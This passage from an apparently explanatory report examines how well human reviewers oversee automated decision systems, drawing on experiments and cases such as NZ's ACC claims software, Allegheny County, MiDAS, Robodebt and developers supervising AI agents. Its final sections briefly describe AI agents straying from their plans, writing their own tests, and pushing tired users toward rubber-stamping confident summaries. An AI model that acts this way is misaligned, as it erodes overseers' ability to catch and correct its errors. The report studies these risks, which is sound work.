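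A single score can't show whether people are better at telling right advice from wrong or are just accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants handled 66.9% of the advice correctly with the fullest presentation, up from 61.8% with the simplest. The score rose only because they accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice instead of 67.8%, and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice instead of 43.8%. If half of the advice had been wrong, the same behaviour would have produced scores of about 56% for both presentations.

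The test should therefore report the catch rate and the wrong-override rate separately. It should use errors the system really makes, including both wrong outputs and missing ones, since the Berlin students who got better at one kind did not get better at the other. Some files should come without any output, to show whether the reviewer can still do the work herself, a skill that endoscopists may lose after working with AI. She should retake the test with new cases some months after the training.

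The pass mark depends on the system, because the more accurate the system is, the larger the share of its errors a reviewer must catch to make up for the correct outputs she overrides. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and overrides 2% of correct outputs would improve a system that is right 90% of the time, but not one that is right 95% of the time. A software update that improves accuracy can therefore make a competent reviewer inadequate, unless she also learns to override correct outputs less often.

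Such a test has to be long. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 wrong outputs and 200 right ones, catches 40 of the errors and spoils 4 of the right outputs. The 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 66% to 90%, which is fairly informative, but her wrong-override rate could be from 0.5% to 5%. If the system is right 95% of the time, she might need to catch only 10% of its errors, or as many as 95%, to fix more outputs than she spoils. The agency still wouldn't know whether to keep her.

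With 1,000 right outputs, of which she spoiled 20, the interval would narrow to between 1.2% and 3.1%. She would then need to catch at most about 59% of the errors, and she would pass. Fifty errors among 1,050 files is also close to the error rate in her daily work, so the test would not make her unusually alert. At four minutes a file, the test would take 70 hours. No agency will set an examination that long, but an agency could hide the 50 errors among a few months of ordinary files.

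## Trials of different review procedures

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends on both her training and how her office arranges the work. The office decides when she sees the system's output, what comes with it, whether anyone checks her decisions, and which files reach her.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers commit to their own judgment, or pause, before they see or accept the system's output. Medicine and aviation used such methods first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs", and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

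Committing to a judgement before seeing a recommendation should help because people tend to take a recommendation as their starting point, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a research review for France's privacy regulator, Barot (2024) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Doctors made diagnoses using advice that came from humans, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an algorithm. The more expert doctors rated advice lower when it had the algorithm label, but its quality affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that these doctors may have been influenced because they had no chance to form their own view first, rather than because they were deferring to a machine.

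In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test with AI advice, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient. In some rounds people saw the suggestion at once. In others they had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove:

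| | Meals where the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, though people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the suggestion was right. By subtraction, they picked the right ingredient on roughly 72% of those meals without forcing and 67% with it. Under forcing, some people may never have clicked the button to see the good advice. The AI alone would have been right on 75% of all the meals, which is better than people did with its help.

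The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so a plain 30-second wait may work about as well as a recorded first answer. In an office that allows four minutes per file, the wait would add an eighth to the working time. People also rated the system as more complex with forcing. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, they gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced overreliance most.

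Later results are mixed. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged each recording first were less accurate on the last ten recordings than those who saw the advice first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

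The difference may arise because a first judgment helps only if the reviewer has grounds to stand by it. Someone who has noticed the rice on the plate can see that the AI overlooked it, but someone who has guessed that a patient is not dangerous has weaker grounds for rejecting a different answer from the AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes a related limit. Even when the AI's help is delayed, it still explains only the machine's choice. The paper proposes building the help around the possibilities that the person is considering.

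Recorded first judgments also give the office a human baseline and show how often the reviewer and the system are wrong about the same files. Having reviewers decide every file in full would save no time, so the office could ask for a first judgment on a random tenth of the files.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation should help the reviewer spot bad reasoning, but it is also an argument for the answer. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. The clinicians shown a biased model's predictions did not do significantly better when they also saw explanatory images. Barot describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Those given a system's recommendation and a brief justification did no better overall than those without help, and both groups did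 worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none.

*AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only if checking them took less effort than solving the task. It also cites a finding that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution, and less still when they saw all of it. This may be because a complete solution is easier to check.

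The note "declared wages appear low" is a poor explanation for a benefits specialist because she has to redo the comparison to check it. If the software shows her the payslip beside the employer's record, she can see the mismatch in seconds. The court tool in Los Angeles similarly quoted the case file for each recommendation. But evidence for a flag doesn't help her find errors that the software failed to flag.

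### Confidence and reliability scores

A reliability score describes a system's general performance, while a confidence score describes a single output. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that developers should publish reliability scores instead of encouraging people to trust AI. In their view, trust includes expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons, and no current machine can meet that expectation. They draw on experiments in which reliability scores helped people judge how much to rely on a system.

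One score they recommend is F1, which combines precision (the share of a tool's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real errors that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool with 60% precision and 90% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as a tool with 90% precision and 60% recall, but the two need opposite kinds of review. A specialist should be sceptical of the first tool's flags. She can mostly believe the second tool's flags, but should search the unflagged files for the 40% of errors it misses. An office would do better to give her both precision and recall, and to measure them again after every update.

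Confidence scores are meant to help a reviewer decide which outputs to doubt. In one set of rounds in *To Trust or to Think*, people saw the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence as well. They did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone.

### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), and found that accountability reduced automation bias. They attributed missed events to lapses in vigilance, and wrong actions to people ignoring other information and believing that the automated aid had better judgment.

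Reducing automation bias does not always improve decisions, because a reviewer who fears missing an error may override more correct outputs. Accountability can also discourage overrides. Barot observes that when an organisation treats a decision as the algorithm's, departing from it can seem risky to the reviewer. A specialist who wrongly overrides the software has to explain herself, but she can blame the software if she wrongly approves its output, so approving everything is safest for her. To avoid this, an agency could audit randomly chosen files, whether or not she agreed with the system, and ask for the same written reasons either way. She would also need enough time, since Barot reports that people who must decide very quickly stay close to the algorithm's suggestion.

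### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on how the office combines the two opinions. Take 10,000 files, a system that is right on 95% of them, and two reviewers who each catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
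| One reviewer | 250 | 190 | 60 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 375 | 376 | −1 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 125 | 4 | 121 |

Letting either reviewer override the system catches the most errors, but here it makes as many correct outputs wrong as it corrects. The EU's two-person rule for face matches works this way, since one doubtful reviewer can block a match. That suits cases where a false match is much worse than a missed one. Requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding produces more correct decisions overall but leaves three-quarters of the system's errors uncorrected.

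The figures in the table also depend on each reviewer working as hard as she would alone, and people who share a task tend to work less hard. If each reviewer's catch rate fell from 50% to 30% because she expected the other to find the problems, the two together would catch 51% of errors, about the same as one attentive reviewer. An office can discourage this by hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other and keeping a separate record for each, but it still pays for twice the reviewing time.

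### Seeded errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by adding fake threats to their ordinary work. In a practice called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether she caught or missed it, and her managers get a record of her performance.

The practice of inserting threats addresses the difficulty of finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. With inserted threats, screeners see threats more often and get feedback that real bags seldom provide.

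In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American inspectors had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, years after airports had begun inserting images of banned items into X-ray scans. The tests covered body searches as well as X-rays, so they do not measure X-ray screening alone. They show that inserted images were not enough to make checkpoints secure, but they do not show how screeners would have done without them.

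Seeding can also make reviewers more likely to override any output, right or wrong. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 0.3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 files, she corrects 40 errors and introduces about 30. If seeding raised her catch rate to 60% and her wrong-override rate to 0.8%, she would correct 60 errors and introduce about 79. Organisations that seed errors should therefore tell reviewers about the correct outputs they override as well as the errors they miss.

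Offices face practical problems that airports do not. An invented applicant has no employer to call, so a careful specialist may soon discover the test. If the office instead plants a wrong output in a real person's file, it must make sure the mistake never takes effect.

### New Zealand's claims system

These procedures all leave someone watching a system that is usually right. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) avoided this for most of its claims. It runs a compulsory insurance scheme that covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, and receives about two million claims a year. Staff used to process each claim by hand, although they accepted 96% of them, most without further investigation.

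ACC (2018) describes the system that replaced this routine in September 2018. After a doctor or other health worker files a claim, it works as follows:

1. Automatic checks look for claims that need specialists, such as those for hearing loss, mental injury or harm from medical treatment, and send them to the right team.
2. A statistical model built from 12 million past claims estimates the probability that staff would accept the claim. The diagnosis counts for more than all the other factors together. These include the delay in filing, the claimant's age and certain words in the description of the accident. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. If the score is above a set threshold, the software accepts the claim.
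3. If the score is just below the threshold, a second model estimates how complex the claim is. The software accepts the simple ones, because they cost little and would not benefit from more scrutiny.
4. Everything else goes to staff, who decide whether to accept or decline it.

Some rules override the models. For instance, if a claim lists both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning, the whole claim goes to staff because one diagnosis is doubtful. The models also score very rare diagnoses so low that a person always decides.

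The software cannot decline a claim. If it wrongly accepts one, ACC loses some money and can revisit the decision later, but the error leaves no injured person without treatment. Supporters of the better-than-human threshold admire the design for this reason. Staff do not have to monitor acceptances as they happen, and they decide the remaining claims themselves instead of approving a machine's refusals.

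### How the claims system has worked

In its first week, the system accepted 60% of 33,000 claims, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). An internal review from October 2019, released by ACC (2022), covers the first year. ACC began with a threshold that let the software accept 70% of non-specialist claims. Handling the rest put considerable pressure on staff, and the automatic decisions had been accurate, so ACC lowered the threshold in stages until the software accepted 90%. Within a year, 65% of claims were approved in under an hour, compared with less than 20% before, but the average wait fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5.

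Each week staff checked about 650 of the claims that the software had accepted. After 37,000 checks they had found seven claims that ACC should have declined, or about 0.02%. At that rate, the 1.18 million claims automated in the first year would include roughly 220 wrong acceptances.

The true number may be higher, because an error counted only if one team suspected it and a second team then declined the claim, and either team could have missed some. ACC could find out how many by adding known invalid claims to the weekly sample. In most of the seven errors, the accident described could not have caused the injury, and the approval software could not recognise this.

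Before the launch, the claimants' advocate Warren Forster said that ACC's figures on past refusals came from an "inaccurate dataset", as Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process* reports. If staff had wrongly refused claims for some kind of injury in the past, the model would learn to send similar claims to staff, who might refuse them again. The ban on automatic refusals does not prevent this. Deloitte's outside check in 2018 covered only a test version of the models.

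Delays after referral can also lead to bad outcomes. ACC declined 2,227 claims filed in 2018 and 9,136 filed in 2025 because the time allowed for a decision had run out. ACC says this may be necessary when it is waiting for medical notes or has lost touch with the claimant, and that it reconsiders when new information arrives. The figures do not show whether automation contributed to the increase.

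ACC has kept the central rule and still promises, in *How we assess claims*, that the system "won't decline any claims". ACC approves 92% of general claims automatically, according to its undated page *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*.

### A new tool that looks for payments to stop

Since June 2026 ACC has used a separate tool, HICO, on people already receiving weekly payments for minor injuries such as sprains. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes internal documents about it. A language model reads medical notes, letters and transcripts of conversations with case managers. In the trial, it sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess", and staff then reviewed those marked "suspend". An early version marked about 80% of claims "suspend", and ACC settled on one that marked about half.

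People still make every decision, but a mistake by this tool would steer them towards taking support away. The documents also show that staff who referred a claim to a clinical adviser were to ask why the adviser thought the person's incapacity was *not* related to the injury, a procedure that works against independent judgment. Under cognitive forcing, they would instead ask for reasons on both sides, or ask for the adviser's opinion before mentioning the flag.

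When staff chose claims for review by hand, clinical advisers recommended suspending about 15% of them. With HICO, the figure rose to 23.5%. The tool may be better at finding people who no longer qualify, or its flags may have swayed the advisers. ACC could tell these explanations apart by giving other advisers the same claims without the flags.

In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), an ACC executive says that staff left half of about 2,100 flagged claims unchanged. Among the rest, some people's support increased and others lost theirs, but he could not say how many of each. Reviewers therefore do not simply approve the flags, but it is unclear how often a flag leads to a suspension. The tool, HICO, cannot explain most of the rise in suspension letters from 17,310 in 2021 to 54,139 in 2025, because most of that rise came before its launch.

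### Sending uncertain cases to people

ACC's claims system is one example of a general method in which software decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Reviewers then see fewer files, and a larger share of those files need their attention. However, they never see the errors the software makes with high confidence. In the earlier example, a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and flags 500 cases as doubtful. Of those errors, 25 are among the 9,500 cases it doesn't flag, so they would remain even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

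Shi and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in two language models. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet gave the right one higher confidence about 73% of the time and Gemini about 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Adjusting the confidence scores to match the system's accuracy does not solve this. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time but reports 99% confidence in every case. Changing every score to 65% makes the scores accurate, but the office still cannot use them to choose which cases to refer.

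Another common technique is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among its answers as confidence. This can catch errors the model makes only some of the time, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident. Shi and colleagues used this technique to choose which parts of a question Gemini would leave to people, and Gemini left no parts to people in 86.5% of sessions on the questions about different cultures.

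An office can look for confident errors by checking a random sample of the cases that skip review, as ACC does. The sample has to be large. With 25 errors among 9,500 confident cases, a check of 300 would find no errors about 45% of the time. To find ten errors on average, the office would have to check 3,800 cases, which would take about 250 hours at four minutes each.

It could also send every proposed refusal to a person, however confident the software is. That protects applicants from confident mistakes only if the person examines the case afresh. If the software drafts the refusals and is nearly always right, the person is again monitoring a mostly reliable machine. ACC's claims system avoids this because it never proposes a refusal, and staff receive just the undecided claim.

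## Records of systems in use

ACC can estimate how often its claims software wrongly accepts a claim because staff check a sample every week. Few organisations publish anything similar. Most of what outsiders know about how overseers work in practice comes from researchers who obtained an agency's files or from investigations of serious failures.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether a social worker should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models calculate it from public records, including past child-welfare cases, criminal justice records and use of welfare. One estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from the home, and the other the chance of another call about the child. The screener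 sees the highest score for any child involved. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The county later discovered that the software had been getting facts wrong because database queries were returning zeros where the records held other values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically give false scores to people making decisions about abused children, so the fault gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare opportunity. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, before and after the launch, in which the screener had a real choice.

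Screeners were good at finding families whose scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The social workers who then visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and 15% of the others, so the screeners' suspicions were often justified. When a call deserved the mandatory label but the displayed score was too low to trigger it, screeners sent it for investigation about as often as calls that showed the label, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

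Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated those calls about as often as correctly scored ones. They declined 34% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it only because of the fault. They were therefore more likely to decline falsely labeled calls, but still investigated 57% of them. These figures only approximate catch rates and wrong-override rates, because a screener can have a good reason to decline a call with a correct high score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

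The screeners had information that the score did not reflect. They had heard the caller, and they could still find the correct records in the county's data system. They had learned to read those records before the score existed. Someone hired after August 2016 might not have the same skill, and Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that relied on former manual operators. The tool displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have noticed the false zeros if it had also displayed its inputs, but that they might equally have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

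Screeners would also have investigated the underestimated families more often if they had ignored the score and judged every call for themselves. They clearly didn't ignore it altogether, since after the launch they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But it's impossible to tell from a single case whether a screener rejected a score because it was wrong or ignored scores in general.

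### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, software advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. It scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, then combines the scores into a recommendation. Judges frequently override it, both to release defendants it recommends detaining and to detain defendants it recommends releasing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether these overrides improve decisions.

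A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, however well she chooses, so Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the software rated safest. A judge who differs from the software only in how many people she releases would pick the same 80, so any difference in missed court dates must come from which people she chose.

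Some of the 80 defendants the software would release are people the judge jailed, and nobody can observe whether they would have come to court. The researchers estimated this from other judges' results, which was possible because the court assigns cases more or less at random and some judges release defendants whom others would jail. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

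Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the software would have. On average, their overrides led to about 24 more missed court dates or new arrests per 1,000 defendants released, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better than the software. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, the study covered only 62 judges, so the group that beat the software is about six people.

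Those six or so had similar backgrounds, politics and years on the bench to their colleagues, and they overrode the software about as often and for similar-looking defendants. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, afterwards jailing more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with the case.

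All the judges saw the recommendations, so the study compares judges who had the software's advice with the software alone. The judges might have done even worse without the advice. Some may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates and new arrests, although the law allows no others at this stage. This is a less likely explanation for the judges' worse performance, because the result was similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

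The screeners in Pennsylvania did much better than the judges partly because they were correcting factual errors and could look up the right facts in a database. The judges were trying to predict people's behaviour better than software with no known fault, and they could not look up whether a defendant would appear in court. The studies also tested different things: De-Arteaga and her co-authors examined whether screeners disagreed more with wrong scores than with right ones, while Angelova and her co-authors examined whether disagreement improved the results overall. Reviewers can disagree more with wrong outputs than with right ones and still fail to improve the results if they override too many good outputs.

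### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without the software. A study from Poland raised the possibility that even very experienced people lose such skills within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one.

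In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares only the examinations done without AI. In these, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

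Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer growths, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each inspection took. Seasonal changes or a general trend could also be responsible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

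When the AI was on, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when the doctors had worked without AI a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance, but lost skill alone does not easily explain it. If the doctors had merely become dependent on the AI, one would expect them to do at least as well as before when they had it. A change in patients or workload could explain the difference, since it would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer another interpretation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already lost some of their skill.

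The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the total drop. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

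In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but disputed its meaning. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts, and that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They suggested regular work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. These measures are sensible, but they don't help a patient whose doctor missed a growth on a day without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same correspondence, calling their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asking for better trials.

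One followed in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
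|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate of a 31% fall is outside that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian results, though a smaller one is possible.

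Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. If so, the risk is greatest for people who usually have the system but must occasionally work without it, as most overseers do. The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. The doctors estimated polyp size themselves, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and they had all gained many months of practice by then, which could hide a loss.

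### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as unemployment fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this error rate applied to cases the computer had decided.

The unemployment agency finished a larger review in 2017. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

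A 44% error rate is very high for accusations of fraud, but staff may still have caught most of the computer's mistakes. Suppose the computer would have made 100 accusations, of which 85 were wrong, and staff let all 15 correct ones stand. For 44% of the remaining accusations to be wrong, staff must have missed about 12 wrong ones and stopped the other 73, a catch rate of 86%. This calculation is generous to staff because it assumes that both groups of cases were alike, and staff may well have received easier or clearer ones. Still, it shows that when a system is very bad, a good reviewer can catch most of its errors and still leave a high error rate. If only 10 of the 100 accusations had been wrong, the same catch rate would have left between one and two wrong ones.

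A system with those results would have failed any test on files with known answers. In most cases no one could have intervened, because the state had replaced the reviewer along with the rest of the process. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as "designed to operate without human oversight". Claimants who later sued said the software sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

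In the autumn of 2015 the agency said that employees would start to double-check the findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In a 2016 report, the state auditor also told the agency to explain better to people why it was accusing them. This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, since a claimant usually knows more about her own wages than any reviewer does, but can point out a mistake only if she knows why she is being accused. The state published at least five critical audits of the agency between 2011 and January 2017, but they did not stop the accusations in time.

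### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a simple fault. The government compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the yearly income evenly across fortnights.

For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. The software would spread her income evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Although she had truthfully reported earning nothing during her 13 fortnights on benefits, she would appear to have concealed A$13,000. This averaging is correct only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits seldom do.

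Before Robodebt, staff investigated income mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the people accused had to do that work, and some had to find payslips from years earlier. In July 2023, a royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts would not be lawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, and the government later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

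Better training would have changed little, because some staff already understood the fault well. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in writing in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Even without the managers' targets, a reviewer could have stopped only individual notices, because nobody at her level could change the rule that produced them. Correcting files one by one is a poor remedy when a system makes the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, even if the reviewer catches every mistake.

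### The safety driver in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had completed Uber's training and had the authority to brake or steer at any moment, but her phone had distracted her. The NTSB found that the car's software waited one second after recognising an emergency, in case it was mistaken, and sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

Uber could not depend on the software either. The company was testing the car because nobody had yet shown it to be safe. According to the NTSB, the system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified the woman with the bicycle, it also discarded its record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict.

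A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded data, but could also have watched the road and might have made it harder for the operator to look at a phone. Managers could have checked video of the operators to see whether they were watching the road, but rarely did. Every long monitoring job involves similar choices, and a company that expects people to become complacent can check whether they have.

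The blame shifted largely to the operator, as in the pattern Green describes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but even an attentive operator would have protected people from this failure only when she noticed it in time, whereas a car that braked for pedestrians would have protected them at every crossing.

### Developers who oversee AI agents

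Software developers now do a newer kind of oversight, in which they are responsible for the work of an AI agent. The agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing several files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day.

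Developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drew up a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test. Few watched it work. Developers noticed trouble mostly through indirect signs, such as a task taking too long. When they tried to correct an agent halfway through, it often failed to recover, so they stopped it and began again.

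The developers did most of their checking after the agents had written the code. One developer who works on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others found this impossible because the agents produced so much code, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have altered something else.

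Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that the developers used instead:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut has an obvious weakness. An agent may depart from its plan, and tests catch only the errors their author thought of, which is a particular problem when the agent wrote both the code and the tests. The last shortcut removes the check where the developer is least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same job to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although language models often make the same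 mistakes.

These people had more expertise than most overseers will have, and full authority to reject the work, but they had little time and no practical way to follow what the agent had done. Nobody measured how many errors they missed. The shortcuts could be an improvement on full review, since good tests might catch more than a tired person reading thousands of lines. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make it harder to watch the agent and review its work.

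### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission to continue. She has her own work to finish, and most of the requests are harmless, so she begins to approve requests without reading them. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to maintain her skills. When a dangerous request arrives, she is less likely to read it and less able to judge it.

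Companies train AI systems partly on people's reactions to them, which may create a feedback loop that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the company counts her approval as a success, training will favour more such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. Poor oversight could then harm the next version of the system as well as the case at hand.

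Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's having learned not to believe everything a search engine found doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine gives people something to read, while with an agent they must authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, they say, because these help only if the user still has the attention and skill to use them. They also reject the hope that better-trained agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training itself relies on human approval.

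The first half of the argument is well supported. The older research on complacency fits it, and so do the developers' shortcuts, though Passi co-wrote both papers. The claim about lost skill is weaker because it relies partly on developers' own accounts and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, neither of which measures how well anyone catches an agent's mistakes. The Norwegian doctors show that skill does not always fade. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not report a case of it.

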